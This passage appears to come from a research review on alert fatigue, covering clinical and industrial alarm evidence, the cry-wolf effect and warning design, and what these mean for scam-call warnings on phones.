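Allergy alerts are an obvious target for suppression, since a patient who has already taken a drug safely can probably take it again. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers received in 2023 at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug listed in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned a related drug.

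In 70% of the allergy alerts, the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. The researchers concluded that the software might be able to safely suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts. But they did not switch any alerts off, and they assumed that patients had tolerated the drugs they were given, without checking for reactions. A few drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can also cause a reaction in someone who tolerated them earlier.

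The doctors' own decisions can't confirm the estimate either. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had taken the drug before, 98.8% when there was no record of this, and 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Doctors weighing each patient's history would presumably have treated these cases differently, so many of the overrides may have been automatic.

### Machine-learning filters

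A filter trained on past data can learn which alerts tend to be useless without anyone writing a rule for each. Most of the evidence comes from stored records. Of the ten studies that Graafsma and colleagues found, only two put a filter into use in a hospital, and none tested one outside the hospital that supplied its data. In a simulation on intensive-care records, *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* reported that a neural network produced 38.4% fewer false alarms than fixed limits but missed 15.4% of real events.

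*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a filter in everyday use in Scotland. The 445 patients had small heart monitors under the skin, which send recordings of suspicious rhythms to a clinic. In May 2025 the manufacturer's AI began removing recordings it classified as false. Safety rules let some recordings through regardless of the AI's classification, such as those that came with symptoms or showed an irregular rhythm lasting over an hour.

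The number of alerts that staff reviewed fell by 1,752, from 4,261 to 2,509, but the filter removed only 1,007, so the other 745 must have disappeared for some other reason. One possible explanation is that the follow-up was shorter than reported. The paper gives it as 12 months before the filter went live and 12 months after, but the paper came out in April 2026, less than 11 months after the filter went live.

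Alexander and colleagues did not check whether any of the 1,007 removed alerts mattered. Even if an expert had examined them all and found none that did, about 1 in 300 of the alerts the filter removes could still plausibly matter. *Beyond Human Error*, a review of medication safety in intensive care, calls for trials comparing filtered and unfiltered alerts to establish that the filtered ones are as safe.

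A high acceptance rate can also be misleading. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* describes a machine-learning system that raised alerts on only 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of those alerts. But a doctor could accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the patient's record and still prescribe the same drug. The study had no comparison group.

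### How control rooms limit alarms

Oil refineries and power stations had the same problem earlier. In 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators on duty had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. Adding an alarm to a computerised control system costs almost nothing, so plants had added thousands.

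Control rooms now draw on EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Under ISA-18.2, a signal counts as an alarm only if the operator has to respond to it in time to prevent a consequence. A message that only informs belongs in a log or on a display.

Engineers review every proposed alarm and write down what would cause it, what would happen if the operator ignored it, what the operator should do, and how long they have. They reject any alarm for which nobody can name an action. They set the priority of the rest based on the consequence and the time available. A common target is for about 80% of alarms to be low priority and only 5% high.

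The guidance also sets targets for how many alarms each operator should get. An average of about one every ten minutes, or roughly 150 a day, is likely to be acceptable, and twice that is about the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood, in which an operator will probably miss something. The targets are for trained people whose job is to respond to alarms, and they are based more on industry experience than on controlled experiments.

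Plants then keep measuring to find the few alarms that produce most of the load, often because of a faulty sensor or a badly chosen limit, and they record any change to a setting. An operator can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, but only for a limited time and with an entry in the log. Hospitals could benefit from the same practice, since their alerts are just as concentrated. In the Scottish study, 7% of patients generated more than 90% of the alerts.

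The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued a safety warning about alarm fatigue in 2013 and made alarm management a national patient-safety goal. In 2014 it required hospitals to develop alarm policies by 2016, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized cardiac telemetry monitoring slashes alarm fatigue, saves lives*. Under the goal, hospitals had to decide which alarms mattered most and who could change the settings. The goal didn't limit the number of alarms, so a hospital could comply without making its wards quieter.

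### Testing alerts silently before release

In a silent test, the software runs on real cases and records when it would have raised an alert, but shows nothing to staff. The hospital can count the alerts before staff start seeing them, and it gets cleaner evidence about accuracy because an alert that nobody sees can't change what the doctor does next.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used this method to test the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three hospitals near Boston without interrupting doctors. Over eleven weeks and 31,951 hospital stays, the model would have flagged about 4,500 stays, or nearly 60 a day, at the threshold Epic suggested for a first evaluation. Only 14.5% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. When each score was counted separately, only 4% of alerts were correct,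 or 24 false alerts for each true one.

Tuttle and colleagues also modelled a popular remedy, muting further alerts for eight hours after the first. The model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that an early false alert often silenced a later alert that would have come nearer the onset of sepsis. A phone that stopped warning for the rest of a call once the user tapped "Not a scam" could fail similarly, because the request for money tends to come late.

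A phone maker could run a scam detector silently too, and would learn something useful even without knowing which calls were scams. If the detector flags 1% of calls and at most 0.1% of calls are scams, at most a tenth of its warnings can be correct. The phone would only need to send back a count, which makes it easier to keep a promise that conversations never leave the device.

### Which remedies would work on a phone?

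Ranking alarms by severity and requiring each one to call for a defined action both transfer easily to scam warnings. A phone can deliver a warning quietly or loudly in several ways, which a later section covers. "Hang up and call the number on your bank card" would pass an industrial alarm review, but "Be careful" would not because it doesn't name a specific action.

Limits on the number of warnings can be applied to scam warnings with two changes. The limit has to be far lower than in a control room, because watching for alarms isn't a phone user's job. The most serious warnings also need to be exempt, because a scammer who knew about a weekly limit could use it up with a decoy call. Even then, one company can't limit the total if several apps on the phone issue their own warnings.

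Remedies that depend on trained staff transfer badly to scam warnings. The nurses in Boston could tell a needless alarm from a real one and adjust the limit with a colleague's agreement. A person on the phone with a convincing imposter has no such colleague, and the imposter would talk them through changing the setting. Users also have no committee like the Baltimore doctors' to say which warnings they could do without. The phone maker decides for everyone, and it has commercial interests in the outcome.

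A harmless history is also weaker evidence of safety with scams than with drugs. A drug that a patient tolerated last year is probably safe, but romance scammers deliberately spend weeks building a harmless history. Learning from overrides is even riskier, because a detector trained on users' "Not a scam" taps would learn not to flag the most convincing scams.

Scammers can also adapt to an alarm, whereas sepsis looks the same whatever threshold a hospital sets. A scammer can buy the phone and rehearse a script until no warning appears, or tell the victim in advance to expect a mistaken warning. A detector that performed well before release may therefore catch fewer scams six months later, even if the software hasn't changed. Phone makers have to keep measuring its performance, which is harder for them than for hospitals.

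### When a warned user hangs up, nobody learns who was calling

A hospital usually finds out within days whether a patient had sepsis. When a phone warns someone about a call and they hang up, the call gives no further evidence of whether the caller was a thief or the bank's real fraud department, so a false warning can look as successful as a correct one.

#### Asking the user later

The simplest remedy is to ask users whether the call was a scam. Their phone could send the question the next day, once they have had time to call the bank. Suppose 300 people answer, and 150 say the call was a scam, 60 say it was genuine and 90 never found out. Among those who know, 71% of the warnings were right. For the whole group, the true share lies between 50% and 80%, depending on how many of the 90 unresolved calls were scams. People who ignore the question may differ from those who answer, for example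 because they are ashamed of having lost money.

This works poorly for misses. In the earlier example of 100,000 calls, only about 1 in 10,000 of the calls without a warning was a scam, so a random survey would need about 10,000 answers to find one. Asking known victims whether their phones warned them is more efficient. Banks and police could help, but victims who report may have met different kinds of scam from those who don't.

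When Android confirms with a bank's app that the bank is calling, any scam alert during that call is a false alarm. Counting those alerts would give Google a false-positive rate on some of the legitimate calls that sound most like fraud. The rate would not cover calls from clinics, couriers or debt collectors.

#### Withholding some warnings at random

None of these methods shows whether warnings prevent losses, because the people who heed a warning may be those who would have escaped anyway. A randomised trial would. For example, a company whose detector flags 20,000 calls could withhold the warning on 2,000 of them, chosen at random. If 4% of the people without a warning lose money, against 2% of those who got one, the warnings prevent about one loss for every 50 shown. The margin of error on that two-point difference would be about one percentage point either way.

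In that trial, 80 people in the unwarned group lose money, and 40 of them would have kept it if the phone had warned them. The company had reason to suspect fraud and deliberately did not warn them. Medical researchers justify a comparable trial only while experts are unsure whether the treatment helps. They also ask for consent, appoint outsiders to monitor the results, and stop early if one group is clearly doing worse. Getting consent is difficult here because users who know that some warnings are missing may become more careful on every call, which would change the result.

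A company could answer much of the question with less harmful designs. It could withhold warnings only on calls that score near the threshold, where it is least sure that warning is right. It could launch the feature region by region in random order, so that nobody loses a protection they already had, or give everyone a warning and randomise only the wording or strength. But a trial near the threshold reveals little about the clearest scams, a staggered launch measures the effect only once, and comparing two wordings can't show whether either is better than no warning.

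## Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

False alarms make people slower to respond to true ones. When people can't check an alarm, false alarms also lead many of them to ignore true ones. This effect is strong in laboratory tasks, but in some of them it nearly disappears once people can check. Field evidence is mixed. One study of air traffic controllers found no sign of the effect, while a study of American tornadoes linked frequent false alarms to more deaths. Nobody has measured the effect for scam warnings over months of ordinary phone use.

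### Cancelled shocks

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the first long series of experiments on the problem. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), he describes threatening volunteers with an electric shock, cancelling it, and then threatening them again. The second threat frightened them less than the first. Breznitz called this loss of credibility the false alarm effect, now better known as the cry-wolf effect.

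A person can be less frightened by a warning and still act on it. In one version of the experiment, three successive warnings led up to the shock, and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz suspected that the relationship between fear and protective action depended on when people made their decision, and he next put people under time pressure.

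Breznitz also separated "naive" dangers, such as storms, from "cynical" ones, in which an opponent can exploit false alarms. Scams are cynical dangers. A burglar can set off an alarm night after night until the owner switches it off, and a scammer can likewise benefit when a detector's false alarms have already annoyed its user.

Correct warnings can also look false. *Crying Wolf* (Mackie, 2011) points out that in the original fable the boy saw a real wolf each time, but the villagers' noise scared it off before they saw it, so they decided he was lying. Similarly, when someone hangs up on a scammer after a warning, the danger disappears before they see it.

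### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, argued in papers from 2001 and 2004 that false alarms and misses should have different effects on users. False alarms should reduce compliance (acting on alarms), because they make an alarm weaker evidence of danger. Misses should reduce reliance (relaxing when there is no alarm), because they make silence weaker evidence of safety. If a detector never misses a scam, its silence is completely trustworthy however many false alarms it raises. More false alarms should therefore make a sensible user more sceptical of its alarms but no less relaxed when it is silent.

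Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In half of the 80 scored trials, the needle left its safe range and the student had to press a key as quickly as possible. Three of the four groups had an automatic aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure. The researchers told the students whether their aid was perfect and, if it wasn't, which kind of mistake it made.

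| Group | Failures that set off the alarm (of 40) | False alarms (in 40 trials without a failure) | Average time to report a failure | Average time when the alarm was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | none | none | 0.82 s | none |
| Perfect aid | 40 | 0 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Aid with false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Aid with misses | 8 | 0 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Misses had the effect Meyer predicted. Students whose aid missed most failures watched the gauge more closely and tracked the ball less well, but they responded to alarms as fast as students with a perfect aid.

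False alarms hurt performance more than predicted. Students whose aid gave false alarms took more than twice as long to report a failure as students with no aid. They also tracked the ball badly while the aid was silent, when they had no reason to look at the gauge. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 in the group with misses and 131 or less in the other two groups.

Dixon and colleagues suggest several explanations. The frequent alarms may have distracted the students. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may have convinced students that the aid was generally unreliable. Or students may have glanced at the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alarm quickly, although their slow responses are evidence against this.

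The students still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, compared with 100% in the group with misses, and the extra time they took suggests they were checking the gauge first. They agreed with 35% of the false alarms. The experiment had only eight people per group, one of whom the researchers excluded, and the difference in tracking between the two flawed aids could easily be due to chance.

Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. For a scam detector that rarely warns, some loss of reliance would do no harm and might help, since the absence of a warning is weak evidence of safety.

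### Answering some alarms and not others

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which is the probability matching suggested earlier for clinicians. The other 10% or so responded to nearly all or nearly none. Some alarms used more urgent colours and sounds than others, but this changed response rates only modestly, according to Bliss's dissertation on this work, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993).

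Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random 25% of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while someone who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. But accuracy is the right measure only if both mistakes are equally harmful. When a missed scam costs thousands of dollars and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary phone call, it can make sense to respond to every alarm even if most are false.

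An average response rate can also hide large differences in how people respond. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. A red light flagged containers that might be faulty, and the students decided whether to send each one for rework while also doing arithmetic. They could not check whether an alarm was true. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, and the students knew the figure for their group.

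The average response rates looked a lot like probability matching. In the second half of the experiment, students responded to about 16% of the alarms when 10% were true and to almost all when 70% or more were true. But of the 35 students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 responded to some and not others, and three responded to nearly every one.

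If users heed 40% of scam warnings, everyone may be heeding some of them, or 40% of users may be heeding all of them while the rest have stopped paying attention. In the first case, sending fewer, better warnings might lead users to heed a larger share. In the second, most users have no protection and might not notice that the warnings had improved.

### What changes when people can check

Manzey and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new students and added a button that showed whether a container was really faulty. Each check took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. The researchers had expected students to skip the check when 90% of alarms were false, since any given alarm was then very likely to be false.

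Students in the two groups with the least reliable alarms checked nearly all of them. Only two ignored more than half, and nobody in the study ignored 90% or more. These two groups also made the most correct decisions about alarms, 98% when one alarm in ten was true and 95% when three in ten were. Students with more reliable alarms often acted without checking and were right 82% to 87% of the time. Students seemed to accept a 10% risk of reworking a good container but not a 10% risk of letting a bad one through, although both mistakes carried the same penalty.

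The checking meant students got less arithmetic done. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, they completed an average of about 61 problems, compared with 75 when they couldn't check.

In a third experiment, with 60 students, checking an alarm took about 14 seconds, and still only three students ignored more than 80% of the alarms. In a fourth, adding another task to the students' workload changed how they dealt with alarms. So willingness to check seems to depend more on how busy people are than on how long the check takes.

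A scam call is closer to the busy condition. The caller keeps talking, insists that the matter is urgent, and may forbid the victim to hang up. Checking a warning also takes longer than 14 seconds and is less certain than pressing a button that always shows the truth. People can call their bank to find out whether it was on the line, but they have no similar way to find out whether an online friend is honest. At the earlier example's rate of 36 false alarms a year, checking each one with a ten-minute call would take six hours a year, and some people would probably stop checking.

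According to Mackie, people who receive a disaster warning most often look for confirmation themselves, by checking the wind or the horizon or asking the neighbours. They may seem to be ignoring the warning when they are only delaying their response. This delay can be fatal in a fire, but it is useful during a scam call as long as the person doesn't send money in the meantime.

### Is an aid that is right less than 70% of the time worse than none?

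In a 2007 review, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 35 results from 20 experiments to compare how people performed with imperfect aids and with no aid. The benefit of an aid shrank steadily as its reliability fell, and below about 70% reliability, people did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability mattered most when people were busy, presumably because they had less time to check whether the aid was right.

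Designers often use 70% reliability as a rule-of-thumb minimum, but this works poorly for scam warnings. Reliability here means the share of all judgements that are correct, including correct decisions not to warn. The detector in the earlier example is about 99% reliable, although about 92% of its warnings are false. The rule makes more sense in a laboratory, where the dangerous event may occur in half of the trials, so reliability and positive predictive value are often similar.

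Two aids with the same reliability can also have different effects. Both flawed aids in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues were right in 48 of 80 trials, or 60%. Students whose aid raised false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no aid, while those whose aid missed failures did about as well as students with no aid.

The break-even point also depends on how well people do without the aid. The students were good at reading the gauge themselves, so a bad aid could make their performance much worse. A person who can't recognise a cloned voice or a fake investment site has less to lose from a mediocre detector. The 70% figure describes performance within an experiment, so it doesn't predict when annoyed users will switch a feature off.

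### Air traffic control and severe weather

Air traffic controllers get an alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar records to examine 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not miss more of the true ones or respond to them more slowly, and aircraft there did not come too close more often than at the other facilities.

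Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. This weakens the study as a test of the cry-wolf effect, since a controller who has already spotted the problem isn't responding to the alert. The study also covered only five facilities, which is a small number for detecting a trend.

The results also don't show what happens when almost every alert is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 alerts false in one West African airspace over 11 months. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded,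 so the figures can't show whether controllers were ignoring alerts that mattered.

The evidence on weather warnings is mixed. In a 2009 paper, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher. Simmons and Sutter controlled for other differences between tornadoes and places, but they didn't observe how people responded to warnings, so something else about those areas could explain part of the gap.

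In a laboratory experiment at the University of Washington, participants received advice about when to salt roads against ice and earned virtual money for good decisions. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that the normal level was 29 false alarms in 45 recommendations, and that one group got nine more. If the number of correct recommendations stayed the same, that would raise the share of false ones from 64% to about 70%. This group trusted the advice less, followed it less and earned less. The researchers called false alarms a subtle factor. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

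Hurricane evacuations show less of an effect. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both storms made landfall in North Carolina. Dow and Susan Cutter studied how residents responded and concluded that the first false alarm had little influence on whether people left for the second storm (Dow, 1998).

Reviewers have trouble summarising this literature. Mackie notes that some researchers call the cry-wolf effect a myth and then, in the same paper, describe people becoming complacent after repeated warnings. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, at first thought the effect was weak because people understand that a false alarm is a much smaller problem than a disaster without a warning. Three years later, writing about flu pandemics, he considered it a serious problem. The UCL Warning Research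 Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that warnings for hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at getting people to act early.

### What might explain the difference

How disruptive it is to respond may explain part of the difference, but not all of it. A controller can change an aircraft's course with a short instruction, while sheltering from a tornado interrupts work or sleep, so it is reasonable to want better evidence before sheltering. But leaving home for a hurricane is far more disruptive than going down to a basement, and the South Carolina residents seem to have done it again after a false alarm.

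It may also matter whether people can see why the alarm went off. An air traffic controller can usually understand a false alert, because the screen shows two aircraft heading towards each other, even if they would have passed safely. The coastal residents could follow the storm on television and see it strike the next state.

A false alarm that people can understand may also look like a near miss, which can suggest that the danger is real. If a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, forecasters record the warning as false, but a resident who saw the damage may feel they had a lucky escape. But people can also conclude from a near miss that they coped well and have less to fear next time.

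When faulty equipment causes a false alarm, people get no explanation and have had no near miss. In Carnation, a town in Washington State, a siren meant to warn of a dam failure has gone off by mistake many times. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a resident said that people there now had "the 'cry wolf' thing". She said that if the siren sounded again, she would probably still feel a rush of panic, but she would wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

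This account fits the cases, but they differ in many other ways, including how much training people had and how many alarms they received. To test it, researchers would have to vary the reason shown for an alarm while keeping the share of false alarms fixed.

False scam warnings may or may not make people ignore later ones. Suppose a phone warns that a call is a likely scam while the user is talking to a clinic. If the screen gives no reason, the user learns only that the detector is wrong about clinics. If the screen explains that the caller asked for a date of birth and a card number, the user can see that a scammer might have asked for the same things, and may take the next warning seriously. The explanation has to be accurate, but in the rental experiment, models sometimes gave the wrong reason for a correct warning.

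Users lose little by hanging up on a stranger. They stand to lose much more by heeding a warning when the caller might be a hospital with test results, or when the warning is about someone they have come to love. The cry-wolf effect may therefore be weakest for calls from unknown numbers and strongest in long romance scams, where acting on a warning means ending a relationship.

### What nobody has measured for scam warnings

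In a laboratory study by Chen and colleagues (2021), 865 participants used phishing-website detectors that differed in accuracy. Participants' trust in the detector affected how much they relied on it and how well they avoided the fake sites. This supports the idea that accuracy affects behaviour through trust, but a laboratory session can't show how trust changes over a year.

Scam warnings on a phone come far less often than the alarms in these experiments. The students in the chemical plant experiment judged 200 containers in under half an hour, and they knew in advance how reliable the alarm was. The phone user in the earlier example gets a false alarm about every ten days and a correct one every three or four months. With so few warnings, one false alarm on an important call could matter more than the overall false alarm rate. Between warnings, people might also forget earlier false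 alarms or what the warning means. The clinical records cover years, but they concern professionals who receive thousands of alerts.

We lack evidence on how people's response to a true scam warning changes with the number of false ones they have received over several months. With that evidence, a phone maker could tell whether the third false alarm does as much harm as the thirtieth, and whether trust recovers during a period without false alarms.

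A company couldn't get this curve by comparing users in its logs, because people who dismiss warnings may differ from people who heed them. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, which studied 17 training campaigns in which a university sent fake phishing emails to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. After allowing for lasting differences between employees and for their earlier behaviour, the researchers estimated that the click itself raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, well below the raw gap of 11 points.

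A phone maker could test whether false alarms make people ignore true ones by randomly assigning users different warning thresholds for a year. Users with a low threshold would get more false alarms. They would also get correct warnings about less obvious scams, which are easier to dismiss, so the company should compare responses only to scams that every threshold would have flagged. If 60% of users in one group hung up on those calls and 50% in another, about 400 calls per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The company would still need to confirm which calls were scams.

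## Which warning designs change what people do?

A warning that stops people until they make a choice changes behaviour far more than one shown alongside what they are doing. Warnings also seem to work better when they appear close to the risky moment and when they name the specific danger, but there is less evidence for this. Nearly all the experiments lasted a single session, and the ones on scams measured people's judgement or suspicion, not whether they lost money.

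### How a warning becomes easy to ignore

Habituation, one of the two explanations for alert fatigue among clinicians, weakens people's response to accurate warnings too. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain how this may happen. People form a mental model of a warning when they first see it, unconsciously compare later warnings with that model, and pay less attention to those that match. A warning that looks different gets more attention. The model also fades during a break from warnings, so people regain some of their lost response.

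Brain scans can measure habituation to warnings, because activity in the brain's visual areas falls when a person sees the same image again. According to Ebert (2023), in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings*, the brain's response to an ordinary warning was already weaker the second time people saw it and kept falling with each repetition. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, used scans and mouse movements to compare ordinary warnings with "polymorphic" ones, whose appearance keeps changing. People habituated much less to the changing warnings.

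These experiments showed people many warnings in one sitting, which rarely happens in daily life, so Vance and colleagues ran two longer ones. In the first, they scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week, recovering only partly between days. The decline was slower for polymorphic warnings, which varied their appearance with a red background, a warning symbol, a jiggle or a zoom. Those four variations had held attention best out of twelve in earlier tests.

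In the second experiment, people installed apps on their mobile devices over three weeks and saw warnings about the private data each app requested. By the end, those who saw standard warnings heeded them much less, while the drop was much smaller among those who saw polymorphic warnings. This is stronger evidence than the scans, since someone can recognise a familiar warning at a glance and still obey it.

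Long studies like these are rare. *Cybersecurity Warnings as Safety-Relevant Learning Mechanisms* (Chiantera, Arciulo and Di Nocera, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of how people respond to security warnings, and none tested whether the effect lasted or carried over to new threats. The review searched only for papers that mentioned learning or training, so it left out much of the field.

Scam warnings are rare, but people may already be habituated to them from seeing everyday notifications. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments on how this habituation carries over to security warnings. It can affect warnings people have never seen before, possibly even when they can consciously tell a warning from a notification. Making warnings look different from notifications, or require a different response, reduced the carryover. A scam alert that looks like a parcel update is therefore more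 likely to be ignored on a phone that shows dozens of notifications a day.

Habituation isn't the only reason people dismiss warnings. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, notes that earlier researchers also blamed misunderstandings about what a warning means or how the system works. In a 2012 laboratory study that Vance and colleagues summarise, 81% of participants ignored a download warning. Of those, 56% said they did so because they saw warnings every day, so many had some other reason.

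### What browser makers learned from millions of warnings

The best evidence of what people do in real life comes from web browsers. Older browsers often showed a notice next to a suspicious page, which people could ignore. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) cites a study in which 79% of participants turned back when a warning blocked the page, compared with 13% when a notice did not block it. All the major browsers now block the page when they suspect a serious threat.

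In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a study of more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through a much larger share of certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm that its connection to a site is private. The rates for these were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

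Certificate warnings often have a harmless cause, such as a wrong clock on the user's computer, so people had good reason to doubt them. Repetition may also explain part of the gap between the browsers, because Firefox by default remembered that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome asked again. Users also dismissed the most common type of certificate error at the highest rate, which Akhawe and Felt took as a sign of warning fatigue.

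Felt and other researchers at Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. They used plainer language, brightly coloured the button for turning back, and hid the option to continue behind a link. In a field experiment published in 2015, the share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points. The researchers also wanted people to understand the warning, but reported that they had failed to achieve that goal.

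A layout can therefore steer people towards the safe choice without teaching them anything. This is good if the warning is usually right, but if it is usually wrong, the layout steers people away from things they wanted without giving them the understanding to resist it.

Later evidence suggests that habituation is no longer the main problem in browsers. In 2018 another Google-led team surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had seen a real warning. Their reasons for heeding or dismissing it varied with the situation, and neither habituation nor any other single problem dominated. Browser makers now also limit how often they warn people. In October 2025 Google announced that, a year later, Chrome would start asking permission before first opening a public site without encryption. Chrome would not keep asking about sites a person visits regularly, and in Google's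 tests the median user saw fewer than one of these warnings a week.

Scam warnings will probably work less well than these results suggest. A browser can stop the page from loading, users usually lose nothing by leaving a strange website, and nobody is talking to them while they decide. On a scam call, the caller can keep talking after the warning appears and argue against it.

### Warning early or late

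Pham, Lenzini and Pöhn, in *How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings*, asked 18 people in Luxembourg to think aloud as they looked at mock-ups of a phishing attack. The mock-ups varied a warning's timing, placement, friction (the effort needed to continue past it) and wording. All 18 knew the study was about phishing, and 11 had a technical background. The study can show how people reason about a warning but not how many would obey it.

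Some participants dismissed a warning in their email inbox but heeded one at the fake login page, because typing a password into the wrong site seemed dangerous to them and following a link did not. Others preferred the early warning because they didn't want to visit the site at all. Unexpectedly, the early warning also made people wonder why a browser extension was reading their email, and one said that this would encourage him to delete the extension.

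A study by Greco and colleagues, which Chiantera and colleagues include in their review, also supports later warnings. People clicked on fewer phishing links when the warning appeared after they had opened the email, particularly if it came with an explanation. However, the explanations took more effort to read and were less suitable for false alarms.

During a phone call, the timing of a warning also affects its accuracy. In *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025) had five language models judge recorded and artificial Chinese calls after each speaker's turn. When the models had to answer "fraud" or "safe", they often decided too soon. For example, one flagged a genuine call about rebooking a flight because the agent mentioned a payment. The researchers then let the models answer "uncertain" and wait for more of the conversation.

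On the artificial calls, where even the legitimate ones contained suspicious words, adding an "uncertain" option raised the share of warnings that were correct from 70% to 85% for Baidu's ERNIE model. The share of scam calls it caught fell from 100% to 94%, and the warnings came later. In one scam call, the detector without the option raised the alarm at the sixth utterance, when a fake police officer mentioned credit card fraud. With the option, it waited until the tenth, when the caller asked for details of the victim's identity card.

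Despite the paper's title, Shen and colleagues had no participants and left a user study for later, so their experiment can't show whether more people would hang up if warned at the sixth utterance or the tenth. An early alert gives victims more time, but they have heard less that would make it believable. A late alert has better evidence behind it, but a victim who hesitates for a few seconds may already have read out the number.

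### Where the warning appears

People have to notice a warning and believe it comes from a source they can trust, and these two needs can conflict. Pham and colleagues placed one version of the warning next to the login box and another in the top right corner of the browser. The one next to the login box was easier to see. One participant called the corner a "white noise zone", and others thought they might mistake a message there for an advertisement or an update reminder.

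But the warning next to the login box looked like part of the web page. One participant thought LinkedIn was showing it to protect its users, which made him feel safe on a fake LinkedIn page. Two others suspected the warning was part of the scam. Those who had doubted the source said the corner version would make them less suspicious, because it overlapped the browser's own frame, which a website can't normally draw on.

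A prominent warning can also draw attention away from better evidence. In the email mock-up, one participant looked so closely at the warning and the link beside it that he missed the sender's address, which was plainly wrong. He was upset when he noticed it later.

During a phone call, the screen is often against the user's ear, so a sound or vibration has to alert them. The operating system also has to make clear that the alert comes from it, since a scammer can send a text that imitates one.

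### Making people stop

Slowing people down can keep them from clicking links automatically. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on why people fall for phishing, describes an experiment by Petelka and colleagues that made people wait a few seconds before they could click a link in an email. They fell for fewer phishing emails, but the wait slowed their work. Someone who opens 50 links a day and waits three seconds for each loses about 15 hours a year. Delaying only suspicious links would waste much less time, but it would protect people only from the scams that the detector catches.

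Pham and colleagues' interviewees also thought friction would make them more careful. One mock-up disabled the login box until the user pressed an "Enable Login" button. Several participants said they would read the warning or check the address again before pressing it. One found the step patronising, and another said he would turn it off if he could. Some became uneasy because pressing the button made them feel responsible for whatever followed. One office worker thought an employer shouldn't offer the button at all.

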